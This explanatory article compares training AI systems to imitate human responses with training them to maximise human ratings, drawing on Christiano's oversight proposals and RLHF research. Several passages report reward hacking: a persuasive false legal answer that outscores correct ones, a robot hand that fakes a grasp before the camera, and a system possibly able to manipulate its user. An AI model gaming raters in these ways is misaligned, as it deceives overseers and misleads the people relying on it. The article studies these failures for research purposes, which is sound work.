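# Imitation versus satisfaction in training a predictor: reproducing human responses or maximising their ratings

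## What is the difference between imitating people and satisfying them?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, usually a continuation or a reply. Developers train it by running it on examples, measuring how far its output falls short of a target, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the gap. They can choose as the target the reply a person would have given, which is *imitation*, or the reply a person would rate most highly, which is *satisfaction*. For many everyday questions the two targets lead to nearly the same text, but they require different data and involve different mathematical problems.

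To train a model by imitation, a developer might ask a person to answer the question "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" The person writes that the tenant can request an itemised list of deductions and then go to the small claims court, and the developer stores the question and answer together. To train by satisfaction, the developer lets the model answer, shows that answer to a person, and stores the person's score, say 4 out of 5. Nobody has written a better answer in the second case, and the person who gave the score may not know how to write one.

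### The two objectives

The question is the *context*, written $x$, and the answer is the *response*, $y$. For a machine that drives or trades, the context is a situation and the response is an action. The model being trained is the *predictor*, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces $y$ in context $x$. People's answers to the deposit question would also vary, so $h(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a person drawn from some chosen group would respond with $y$ in context $x$.

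Imitation looks for the predictor that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

The score is the average log-probability that the predictor assigned to the responses people actually gave. A language model produces text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an explanatory article on the mathematics and AI website Arbital, calls this scoring rule "retrodiction" because the human's actual answer has to look probable in hindsight. The article also describes another way to train an imitator, in which a second model tries to tell the imitator's answers from human ones and the imitator is scored on how well it fools the second model. Language-model developers mostly use the log-probability.

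In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) split 11,118 written conversations about daily life at every turn, with the conversation so far as the context and the next speaker's line as the response. This gave them 76,052 training pairs. Training a small open model on these pairs raised the mean log-probability it gave the real next line from −3.56 to −1.72. If the average is per token, as its size suggests, the trained model gave each token of the human line, on average, about six times as much probability as before.

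Satisfaction looks for the predictor that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the *rating* that response $y$ receives in context $x$. The *rater* is the person, or the person with assistants, whose ratings define success. An essay on the website gwern.net, *GPT 2 preference learning*, compresses the contrast into three words: "Likeable, not likely."

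A rating is somebody's judgement, made under particular conditions and perhaps in a hurry. *True quality* is how good the response is on full and informed consideration. The satisfaction objective includes only the rating, so true quality counts only as far as the rater detects it.

### KL divergence, in both directions

The standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses,

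$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It averages over responses drawn from $P$, so swapping the distributions changes the answer. If $h$ is the distribution of people's responses and $p$ is the predictor's, then roughly, $\mathrm{KL}(h\|p)$ penalises the predictor for leaving out what people say, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|h)$ penalises it for saying what people do not. Suppose half of all people would tell the tenant to write a letter and half would say to go to court, while the predictor says "letter" 99 times in 100. Then $\mathrm{KL}(h\|p)$ is about 1.61 in natural logarithms and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|h)$ is about 0.64. As the predictor's probability of "court" approaches zero, $\mathrm{KL}(h\|p)$ grows without limit, because half of people still give that answer. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|h)$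 stays below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because "letter" is something people do say.

Imitation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(h\|p)$. The algebra takes one line:

$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}[\log h(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}[\log p(y\mid x)].$$

The term with $\log h$ depends only on people, so raising the average log-probability lowers the divergence by the same amount, and the best possible predictor is $p=h$. That term is also unknown, because nobody knows exactly how varied human answers are. This explains why it is hard to tell from the log-probability score when a model is doing badly in absolute terms, a drawback that Arbital lists. A score of −1.72 might be close to the best possible score or well below it.

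The other direction turns up in satisfaction training, as a brake. Developers usually maximise the expected rating minus a penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference predictor, typically the same model as it stood after imitation, and $\beta$ sets how hard the brake bites. The average in this penalty runs over the predictor's own responses.

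### The reward model

Satisfaction training needs many ratings because every new response needs one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive for people to supply every rating when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the rater's judgement and used its predictions in place of human ratings during training. Human raters then had to look at less than 1% of what the system did.

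Their raters did not give scores. They watched two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, separates ratings (one answer, scored from 1 to 5) from rankings (two answers side by side) and reports that almost everyone trains on rankings. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

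$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences count, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people slip even when one clip is plainly better.

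The formula assumes that each response has one score, but Lambert doubts that people's preferences are that orderly. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular on complex matters. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores fits all three choices. So $\hat r$ can differ from true quality because the raters' judgement is wrong or because the model of their judgement is wrong. *Over-optimisation* is training that continues to raise the predicted rating while true quality falls.

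### Who writes the responses

In the imitation formula, $y$ comes from $h$, while in the satisfaction formula it comes from $p$. Most of the practical differences between the two methods result from this change in the source of $y$.

A developer can gather imitation data once, before training, and reuse it for any number of models. When a predictor is trained for satisfaction, the responses that need judging change whenever the predictor does, so a reward model fitted to earlier responses may score later ones inaccurately. The online discussion *on learning to summarize* quotes a warning from the 2017 experiments that training a reward model offline led to "bizarre behavior" and that human feedback had to be "intertwined" with the training. A participant in that discussion suspects that the missing KL penalty explains the trouble, which would make the lesson less general. Even so, production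 teams mostly follow the warning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they rarely make a single pass and keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

Imitation also requires people who can do the task themselves, whereas a rater only has to recognise when it has been done well. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot with many joints and a non-human shape, whose movements nobody can demonstrate. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

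The two methods also differ in which responses they train on. Imitation raises the probability of responses that people wrote. All other responses, absurd or not, become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. Training for satisfaction scores the responses that the predictor itself produces, including absurd ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, notes that reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training on a score) cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, so a good answer it never tries goes unrewarded.

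The dialogue experiment isolates the change because the line the person really wrote defined success in both versions. In the first version, Gandhi and colleagues trained the predictor on that line. In the second, the predictor wrote 16 candidate lines for each context, and a judging model scored how closely each one matched the meaning and information of the real line. The predictor then trained on its own candidates and their scores.

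### Where the distinction comes from

Paul Christiano drew the distinction in blog posts in the mid-2010s, before the 2017 experiments, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to know how a person could stay in charge of a machine that makes more decisions than anyone could review. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight".

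Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes his proposal. Each time the machine needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability 0.001%. Only on heads does it consult a person, who gets the relevant background and may take hours to reply. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and acts on that prediction. One person can therefore oversee many fast machines and still think carefully about each sampled case. The real consultations give the predictor something definite to predict and supply training data. A weak predictor would need them often, but a strong one could manage with very few because it could infer a good deal about the person from other evidence. For example, it could infer from "please be careful with those boxes" that the speaker will object to a plan that drops them.

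The scheme works only if the predicted consultation resembles a real one. In an exchange on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI risk, considered the claim that a system acting on predicted answers fails catastrophically only if a prediction is inaccurate or the real consultation would also have failed. He accepted it with the caveat that a person who is actually consulted after 99 questions whose answers were only predicted has not experienced those 99, and may answer differently from a person who has.

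Predicting "what the person would say" can mean predicting their judgement of a response or predicting the response itself, and Christiano worked out a version of the loop for each. In the rating version, described in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the machine proposes an action, and a human operator occasionally sees the proposal and scores it. The machine learns to propose whatever would score highest if the operator reviewed it. In the imitation version, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person learns about the situation and produces their own action without seeing the machine's proposal. An evaluating model then tries to tell the two actions apart, and the machine earns its score when the evaluator fails.

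Christiano calls the rating *approval*. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In one formulation in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer, Hugh, gets a few hours per question. Raters in practice get less time, and the contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano intends approval to be close to true quality, but a rating made that quickly may not be.

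Because the machine maximises an *expected* rating, the size of each rating matters as well as the order. In Christiano's example, the machine must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It assigns a 1% chance to the bridge collapsing and assumes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the machine crosses. If he would give −1,000 (an illustrative figure) for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating drops to about −9 and the machine does not cross, provided that he would rate staying off the bridge only slightly lower than crossing safely.

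A post on Arbital compares approval-directed agents with two related kinds. *Imitation learners* take the action the user would tell them to take. *Narrow value learners* take the action the user would prefer, and they have to infer this preference because it is neither something the user does nor a judgement the user gives. Christiano calls all three *act-based agents*. They are guided by the user's short-term preferences about the current action, whereas a conventional goal-directed machine pursues a distant outcome. He expected them to tolerate errors well, because even a crude model of people is enough to predict that the user would not approve of, order or prefer being killed. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might come to model people as maximisers of some slightly wrong quantity and then act on that model. Christiano replied that this would be a comically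 bad prediction of a human. Ryan Carey commented that the tolerance looks plausible for a machine that draws its actions from the range of things people do, but much less plausible for one that searches for the highest-scoring action.

Christiano also thought that ratings suit a system too weak to fool its rater, while imitation suits one strong enough to imitate well. But reproducing human responses and finding responses that earn higher ratings than they deserve are separate abilities, and they may not improve together. In Arbital's post on mimicry, he expects practical systems to have uneven abilities, and perhaps to be able to manipulate a user they cannot imitate.

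### How developers train language models in 2026

In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) called imitation a dominant paradigm that researchers seldom thought of by that name. His examples were image classifiers that copied human labellers, translation systems that copied translators, and transcription systems that copied transcribers. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs. Developers of language models now use imitation and satisfaction in sequence, along with a kind of training that is neither.

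| Stage | Who writes the response | What training rewards | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, in existing text | Log-probability of the next token | Imitation |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People, or another model | Log-probability of the stored response | Imitation |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | The predictor | Score from a reward model | Satisfaction |
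| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | People or models, ahead of training | Favouring the chosen response over the rejected one | Satisfaction, from stored responses |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The predictor | A program's check of the answer | Neither |

Pretraining treats each token in a vast body of text as the response and everything before it as the context. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same rule to a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, which teaches the model to reply to requests when it might otherwise just continue the text. In RLHF, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, people compare them, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the predictor to score highly, usually under the KL penalty. DPO drops the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and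 rejected answers. It learns from judgements, as RLHF does, but the responses are fixed before training starts, as in imitation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLVR as RLHF with a verifier in place of the reward model, such as a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. The predictor still learns from its own attempts, but if the check is sound, its score no longer depends on what anyone would have written or what anyone thinks of the result. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often leave out preference tuning altogether where such a check exists. RLHF is still used for questions that have no answer key. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses it for open-ended quality, for which it has no deterministic verifier.

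The Allen Institute for AI is unusually open about the order of training stages in its Olmo models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to make Olmo 3, lists pretraining, two further rounds of training on text, and supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The model then splits into a version for following instructions and a version for reasoning. Both go through DPO and then RLVR, but the instruction-following version first gets another round of fine-tuning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later stages of the smaller and older OLMo 2, gives that model's exact settings. Fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy (the negative of the average log-probability) on the assistant's tokens. In RLVR, the reward is ten times the verifier's score, and the KL coefficient is 0.01.

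In much of this training, other models replace people. The Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million hours of processor time to generate synthetic data, some of it for supervised fine-tuning, so the predictor at that stage partly imitates other models. Models can also rate responses in place of people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preferences of a language-model judge among the common kinds of feedback, but cautions that the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. For the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air*, the developers took the prompts from a dataset of human preferences, left its human labels out of the training, and used an openly available reward model to score every response.

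## When do the two objectives choose different responses?

Suppose for now that the predictor can represent any distribution over responses, has unlimited training data, and always reaches the best possible score in training. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the objective.

### The best predictor under each objective

The imitation score is best at $p=h$, as the KL formula showed, so the ideal imitator gives each response exactly as often as people do. If 30% of people make a certain mistake, it makes that mistake 30% of the time.

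To find the best predictor for satisfaction, take one context and two possible responses, one rated 0.6 and the other 0.9. If the predictor moves a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from the lower-rated response to the higher-rated one, its expected rating rises by $0.3\varepsilon$. It can repeat the move until the lower-rated response has no probability left. The same reasoning applies to every pair with unequal ratings, so the optimum $p^*$ satisfies

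$$p^*(y\mid x)>0\quad\text{only if}\quad r(x,y)=\max_{y'}r(x,y').$$

A single top-rated response gets all the probability, and tied responses can share it in any proportion. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse* and argue that better data would not cure it. Even with perfect ratings, and even if training sampled evenly from all possible texts, the expected rating would still be highest with everything on the best response. (Developers hold the collapse back with the KL penalty.)

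Whether collapse matters depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one. But they value the spread of responses even in those cases, partly because it measures the model's uncertainty. In the earlier deposit example, half of the people would tell the tenant to write a letter and half would tell them to go to court. If raters give the letter 0.71 and the court 0.70, the ideal imitator splits its answers evenly. The ideal maximiser recommends the letter every time because of that 0.01 difference, so its answers no longer show that people disagree.

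### When the objectives agree

The two objectives choose the same response when people always give the response they would rate highest. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) formally define a demonstrator, the person who supplies the responses, as optimal if every response they might give is among the top-rated responses for that context. An ideal imitator of an optimal demonstrator also earns the highest possible expected rating.

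The reverse holds only if each context has a single top-rated response. A mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording. The imitator has to reproduce how often people write each one, whereas the maximiser can give the same one every time. Joshi and colleagues think maximising is usually the right target for answering questions, since one correct solution is enough to win a medal at a mathematics olympiad.

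Whether the two objectives agree also depends on whose ratings count, because the person who writes the responses is often not the person who rates them. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier language-model experiments in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and with researchers 77% and 63% of the time. Choosing between two texts at random would give 50% agreement. A writer who always gives their own favourite answer will therefore sometimes not give the rater's favourite.

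### An example with four responses

The two objectives lead to different responses for four reasons: human answers vary, people make mistakes they would recognise, judging an answer can be easier than writing one, and ratings can be wrong. The following invented figures for the tenant's question show all four.

| Response | Human frequency | Rating | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask for an itemised list of deductions (short, correct) | 0.499 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
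| B: ask for the list, set a deadline in writing, then go to the small claims court (full, correct) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: nothing can be done after moving out (common mistake) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D: rely on an impressive-sounding law that does not exist (persuasive, false) | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The ideal imitator's mean true quality is

$$0.499(0.6)+0.2(0.9)+0.3(0.3)+0.001(0.1)\approx 0.57.$$

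The imitator's average quality is 0.33 below the quality of B. The common mistake C accounts for 0.18 of the shortfall and the short answer A for 0.15, while D accounts for less than 0.001 because people rarely give it. Raters mark C down when they see it, so people could have corrected much of what the imitator gets wrong.

If a maximiser cannot find D, it gives B every time, and its rating and true quality are both 0.9. If it can find D, it gives D every time, which raises its rating by 0.05 to 0.95 but lowers its true quality by 0.8 to 0.1.

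A program can find D by making enough attempts. Suppose it draws $N$ responses from the ideal imitator and keeps the one with the highest rating, a method called *best-of-N*. The averages can be calculated from the table above.

| Responses drawn | Mean rating | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

With ten draws, the program usually finds B and almost never finds D. With a thousand draws, it finds D 63% of the time. The mean rating rises as the number of draws increases, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see steady progress.

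The average damage from D depends on how many contexts contain a response like it. If a maximiser gives such a response in a fraction $q$ of contexts and B in the rest, its mean true quality is $0.9-0.8q$, which exceeds the imitator's as long as $q$ is below about 41%. This threshold assumes that D is useless but not harmful. If D were seriously harmful, with a true quality of −100, the imitator's mean would fall to 0.47, and the maximiser would do worse than the imitator once $q$ passed about 0.4%.

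Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* says the main safety advantage of a machine that copies its user is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." The imitator in the example still gives D, but only as often as people do. Because people may be bad at the task, the essay also suggests imitating a person who has an AI assistant. For instance, one program could handle a robot's basic motions while a person strings them together, and a second program could learn from the combined performance. In the tenant's case, people with a legal reference tool might write B more often and C less often, which would raise the imitator's mean without any ratings.

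### What demonstrations and ratings can teach

Real training uses a finite set of data. A thousand demonstrations from the tenant example would contain about 499 copies of A, 200 of B, 300 of C and one of D. Nothing in the data marks C as a mistake, and C outnumbers B. A developer who tried to improve the imitator by keeping only the most common response would get A, which is worth 0.6. Each demonstration shows a response that somebody found acceptable, but not why another would be worse. The gwern.net essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* makes the same complaint about training on large collections of text, where the model has to copy the bad writing along with the good.

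A learner can get more from demonstrations if it assumes something about what makes a response good. Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions: that the demonstrator's habits come from a small known family, or that the definition of a correct answer does. Habits are much harder to narrow down, because many different habits fit the same definition. If two questions each have ten correct answers, there are more than a million possible demonstrators who choose evenly among some of the correct answers to each.

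Training on log-probability is meant to recover the demonstrator's habits. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail when the definition of correctness is simple but the habits are not. Their method is designed to find that definition, and the number of demonstrations it needs does not grow with the number of correct answers. It is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the demonstrator on average, or about 0.57 in the tenant example, but this guarantee does not rule out C.

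*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a learner has a finite list of candidate rating functions and the demonstrator's responses score highest under all of them. The learner can match the demonstrator without seeing any demonstrations by adding up the candidate ratings and choosing the response with the highest total. Demonstrations are useful only when the candidates disagree about which response is best.

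Maximising ratings has a different weakness, because the predictor learns only from ratings of answers it has tried. If it has tried only A and C, and they were rated 0.6 and 0.3, it learns to prefer A but doesn't learn that a good answer B exists or what B would look like.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a close relative of this problem, in which the training data do contain a correct answer. The model writes out some reasoning, and its reward is the probability $q$ that it then assigns to the correct answer. If $q$ starts out almost at zero, this reward produces no learning. Calculus gives the reason. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and

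$$\nabla q = q\,\nabla\log q.$$

The factor $q$ shrinks the adjustment to almost nothing. Imitation uses $\log q$ as its score, whose gradient lacks that factor, so a demonstration can still teach the predictor a response it would almost never have tried.

A reward model can estimate ratings for responses that nobody has rated, but its estimates may be poor. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one odd result was that an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. The early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones, which would have given the reward model little data about winning.

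### When judging is easier than producing

The maximiser's rise from 0.57 to 0.9 depends on raters who recognise B even though only a fifth of people write it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of difference a *generation-verification gap*, where the rule for judging a response is simpler than the rule for producing a good one. In the paper's maze example, a learner can judge a route by knowing only that it must reach the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce a route it must know which way to turn at every junction.

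In principle, a perfect judge can also produce the best response by trying every possible one and keeping the one it rates highest. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the search needs a predictor that already makes sensible attempts. Swamy and colleagues examine one case where producing a good response is no harder than judging one. Their score counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary. The judge needs the reference to compute the score, and anyone who has the reference can copy it. In their experiments with this score, training against a learned judge no longer helped.

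*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) offers a way to measure the gap for a particular model: subtract the average quality of its answers from the quality achieved when a second model picks the best of $N$. In the tenant example, picking the answer with the highest human rating from ten draws gives a gap of 0.86 minus 0.57, or 0.29. The paper also tests whether the model can describe the faults it detects, by picking answers according to how severe a critique the model can write of them.

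The gap between judging a response and producing one is large for the simulated backflip, which a rater can recognise at a glance. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, and that the robot trained on the formula moved less elegantly than the one trained on human choices. The gap is even larger for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find.

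For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing one, so a rater has little advantage over a demonstrator. According to the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, this is true of adding two 900-digit numbers, and checking someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one.

The same essay also gives cases where a response is harder to evaluate than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A person can easily produce a number with exactly two large prime factors, but somebody who receives only the number has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two.

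When a response is harder to judge than to produce, raters tend to rely on how it looks, so its rating can differ from its true quality even if no one intends to deceive. OpenAI trained a robot hand to grasp objects, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters' view was too flat to show the difference. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

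The size of the gap therefore depends on the task and on what information the rater receives with it. An answer key makes a hard mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for a program. A rater can also ask for evidence. If the person who built the large number supplies its two factors, checking becomes easy again. Reviewers often find it very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm one that somebody points out. But a reviewer who has confirmed and closed one hole still doesn't know whether the program has another.

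Even within the 2017 experiments, the raters' advantage varied from game to game. In the racing game Enduro, a player that moves at random rarely passes another car, so the game's own score gives it little to learn from. Human raters rewarded any progress towards passing, and the player trained on their choices did better than one trained by the same method on the score. In Q*bert, the player trained on human choices failed to get past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the one- or two-second clips were too confusing for raters to judge.

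*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. One of its conditions for easy verification is that the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible, which the rating of D fails to do. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on AI systems that write software, is less hopeful about meeting that condition. It argues that reliable checking has become the harder problem for these systems, because people never fully specify what they want from a program and any check captures only part of it. Training then widens the gap between the check and what people want by favouring whatever passes. In the tenant example, raters accurately judge 999 of every 1,000 answers that people write, and the maximiser chooses the one they misjudge.

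## What happens when the predictor is too weak to imitate?

So far we have assumed that the predictor can represent any distribution over responses. A real predictor may have too few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), too little data, or a training run that got stuck. It then cannot reach $p=h$, so the imitation score can only rank predictors that all fall short. Christiano argued in *Against mimicry* that it can rank them badly.

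### Christiano's argument

Christiano first considers objections to imitation that he thinks a designer can answer. One is that the user is never in the machine's situation. He suggests letting the user operate the machine by remote control, so that their outputs have the same format as the machine's. The user will still see things that the machine does not, but the machine can predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings and treat what it cannot see as uncertainty.

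Another objection is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the problem the person is working on. Christiano replies that a predictor can use any algorithm that helps. If the user is likely to choose a good plan, a planning algorithm can help predict which one. If the user is bad at the task, Christiano relies on the AI assistant mentioned earlier.

Because machines' abilities are uneven, he expects most realistic systems to fail at exact mimicry in any rich domain. The promise that the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do holds only for an exact copy.

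### Stacking blocks

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who trains a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them successfully in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failure. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the two failures look identical.

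The following table compares three robots with the person. *Total variation* is one minus the probability that two distributions share, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The *discriminator* is a judge that sees one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and guesses whose it was.

| Measure | Always fails | Always stacks slowly | Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% |
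|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that person and robot do the same thing | 5% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of a perfect discriminator | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h)$, robot from person | $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ | infinite | infinite |

In every row, the robot that always fails scores better than the robot that always succeeds. The failing robot's behaviour overlaps with the person's 5% of failures, while the successful robot's has no overlap because it stacks slowly, which the person never does. The KL divergence is infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly, because $h$ gives slow stacking zero probability.

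The mixed robot in the last column ties with the failing one on total variation and on the discriminator's accuracy, because both cover the person's 5% of failures. The tie breaks when the discriminator has to output a probability instead of just a guess, as in the usual form of adversarial training. The corresponding measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.59 for the robot that always fails and 0.66 for the mixed one, out of a maximum of 0.69. So Christiano's conclusion holds for that kind of training too.

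The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,p)$, which log-probability training minimises, is infinite for every robot that cannot stack fast, so it cannot rank them. In practice a predictor gives every response at least a tiny probability. If $\delta$ is the most it can give to fast stacking, its average score is

$$0.95\ln\delta+0.05\ln p(\text{fail}).$$

This formula has no term for slow stacking, and any probability the robot puts on it reduces $p(\text{fail})$ by the same amount. If the robot succeeds half of the time instead of never, its score therefore falls by $0.05\ln 2$, about 0.035.

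Under both directions of the KL divergence, then, the best imitator copies the person's relative frequencies among the responses it can manage. If the person had stacked slowly in 10% of trials and failed in 5%, the robot would stack slowly two-thirds of the time. This is one reason for a person to demonstrate a task in a way the machine can copy, as Arbital's post on mimicry proposes.

Training the robot to maximise its rating gives a different result. Suppose a rater gives 1 for fast stacking, 0.8 for slow stacking and 0 for a collapse. The robot's expected rating is 0.8 times its probability of stacking slowly, so it maximises the rating by stacking slowly every time. Christiano considers this the right emulation of the person, although the person never stacks slowly.

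An imitator can also learn slow stacking if the designer describes the behaviour more coarsely. If each trial is recorded only as "success" or "failure", slow stacking counts as a success, and the robot can match the person's record exactly by stacking slowly in 95% of trials and deliberately failing in the other 5%. The designer could also define a distance between responses that puts slow stacking close to fast stacking and far from a collapse. Both methods require the designer to decide that speed matters less than whether the pile stands, which is the kind of judgement a rating supplies. Such a rule is harder to write for text, because two answers can mean the same thing in entirely different words, and changing a single date can change an answer's meaning.

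Robotics provides some evidence that the description matters. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 simulated agents to be indistinguishable from a demonstrator, with 11 demonstrations per task. Discriminators given only the situations the agent reached did almost as well as those also given its movements. When a simulated hand learned to open a door from human demonstrations, ignoring the human's movements worked better.

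The block example works only if the robot's limit is in learning, so that a person can make the arm stack fast but the robot cannot learn how. If the robot is slow because of its motors, remote control removes the problem, since a person operating the same arm would also stack slowly. Limits on learning tend to shrink as models and datasets grow. Christiano's response in *Against mimicry* is to fall back on maximisation. The machine could infer what outcomes the person wants and pursue them, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this the only response that anyone really understood at the time, but he still wanted to repair direct imitation because maximisation also has problems.

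### Answers that rest on missing knowledge

The robot can't stack fast, but a language model can produce any sentence a person can. However, it may lack the information needed to choose the right one. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

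People who know the answer write "Hubbard County", never "I don't know". For a model that lacks the fact, "I don't know" is therefore a sensible response that the demonstrators never give, like slow stacking. Suppose the model can narrow the answer to ten equally likely places. If it gives each a probability of 10%, the log-probability of the correct one is −2.3. If it moves half of its probability to "I don't know", that falls to −3.0. Imitation therefore favours a guess that is wrong nine times in ten. A rater who gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error would rate guessing at −0.8 on average and prefer "I don't know". But a rater who gives 0 for both an error and "I don't know" would also favour guessing.

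Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on many such facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, varying the examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on questions that had not appeared in training.

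The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm until longer training had taught it more than a few. A copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at its best, but 25.8% once it had memorised its training data. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The overall accuracy of a copy trained on the natural mix of facts fell only from 43.5% to 41.8%. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of answering without supporting knowledge.

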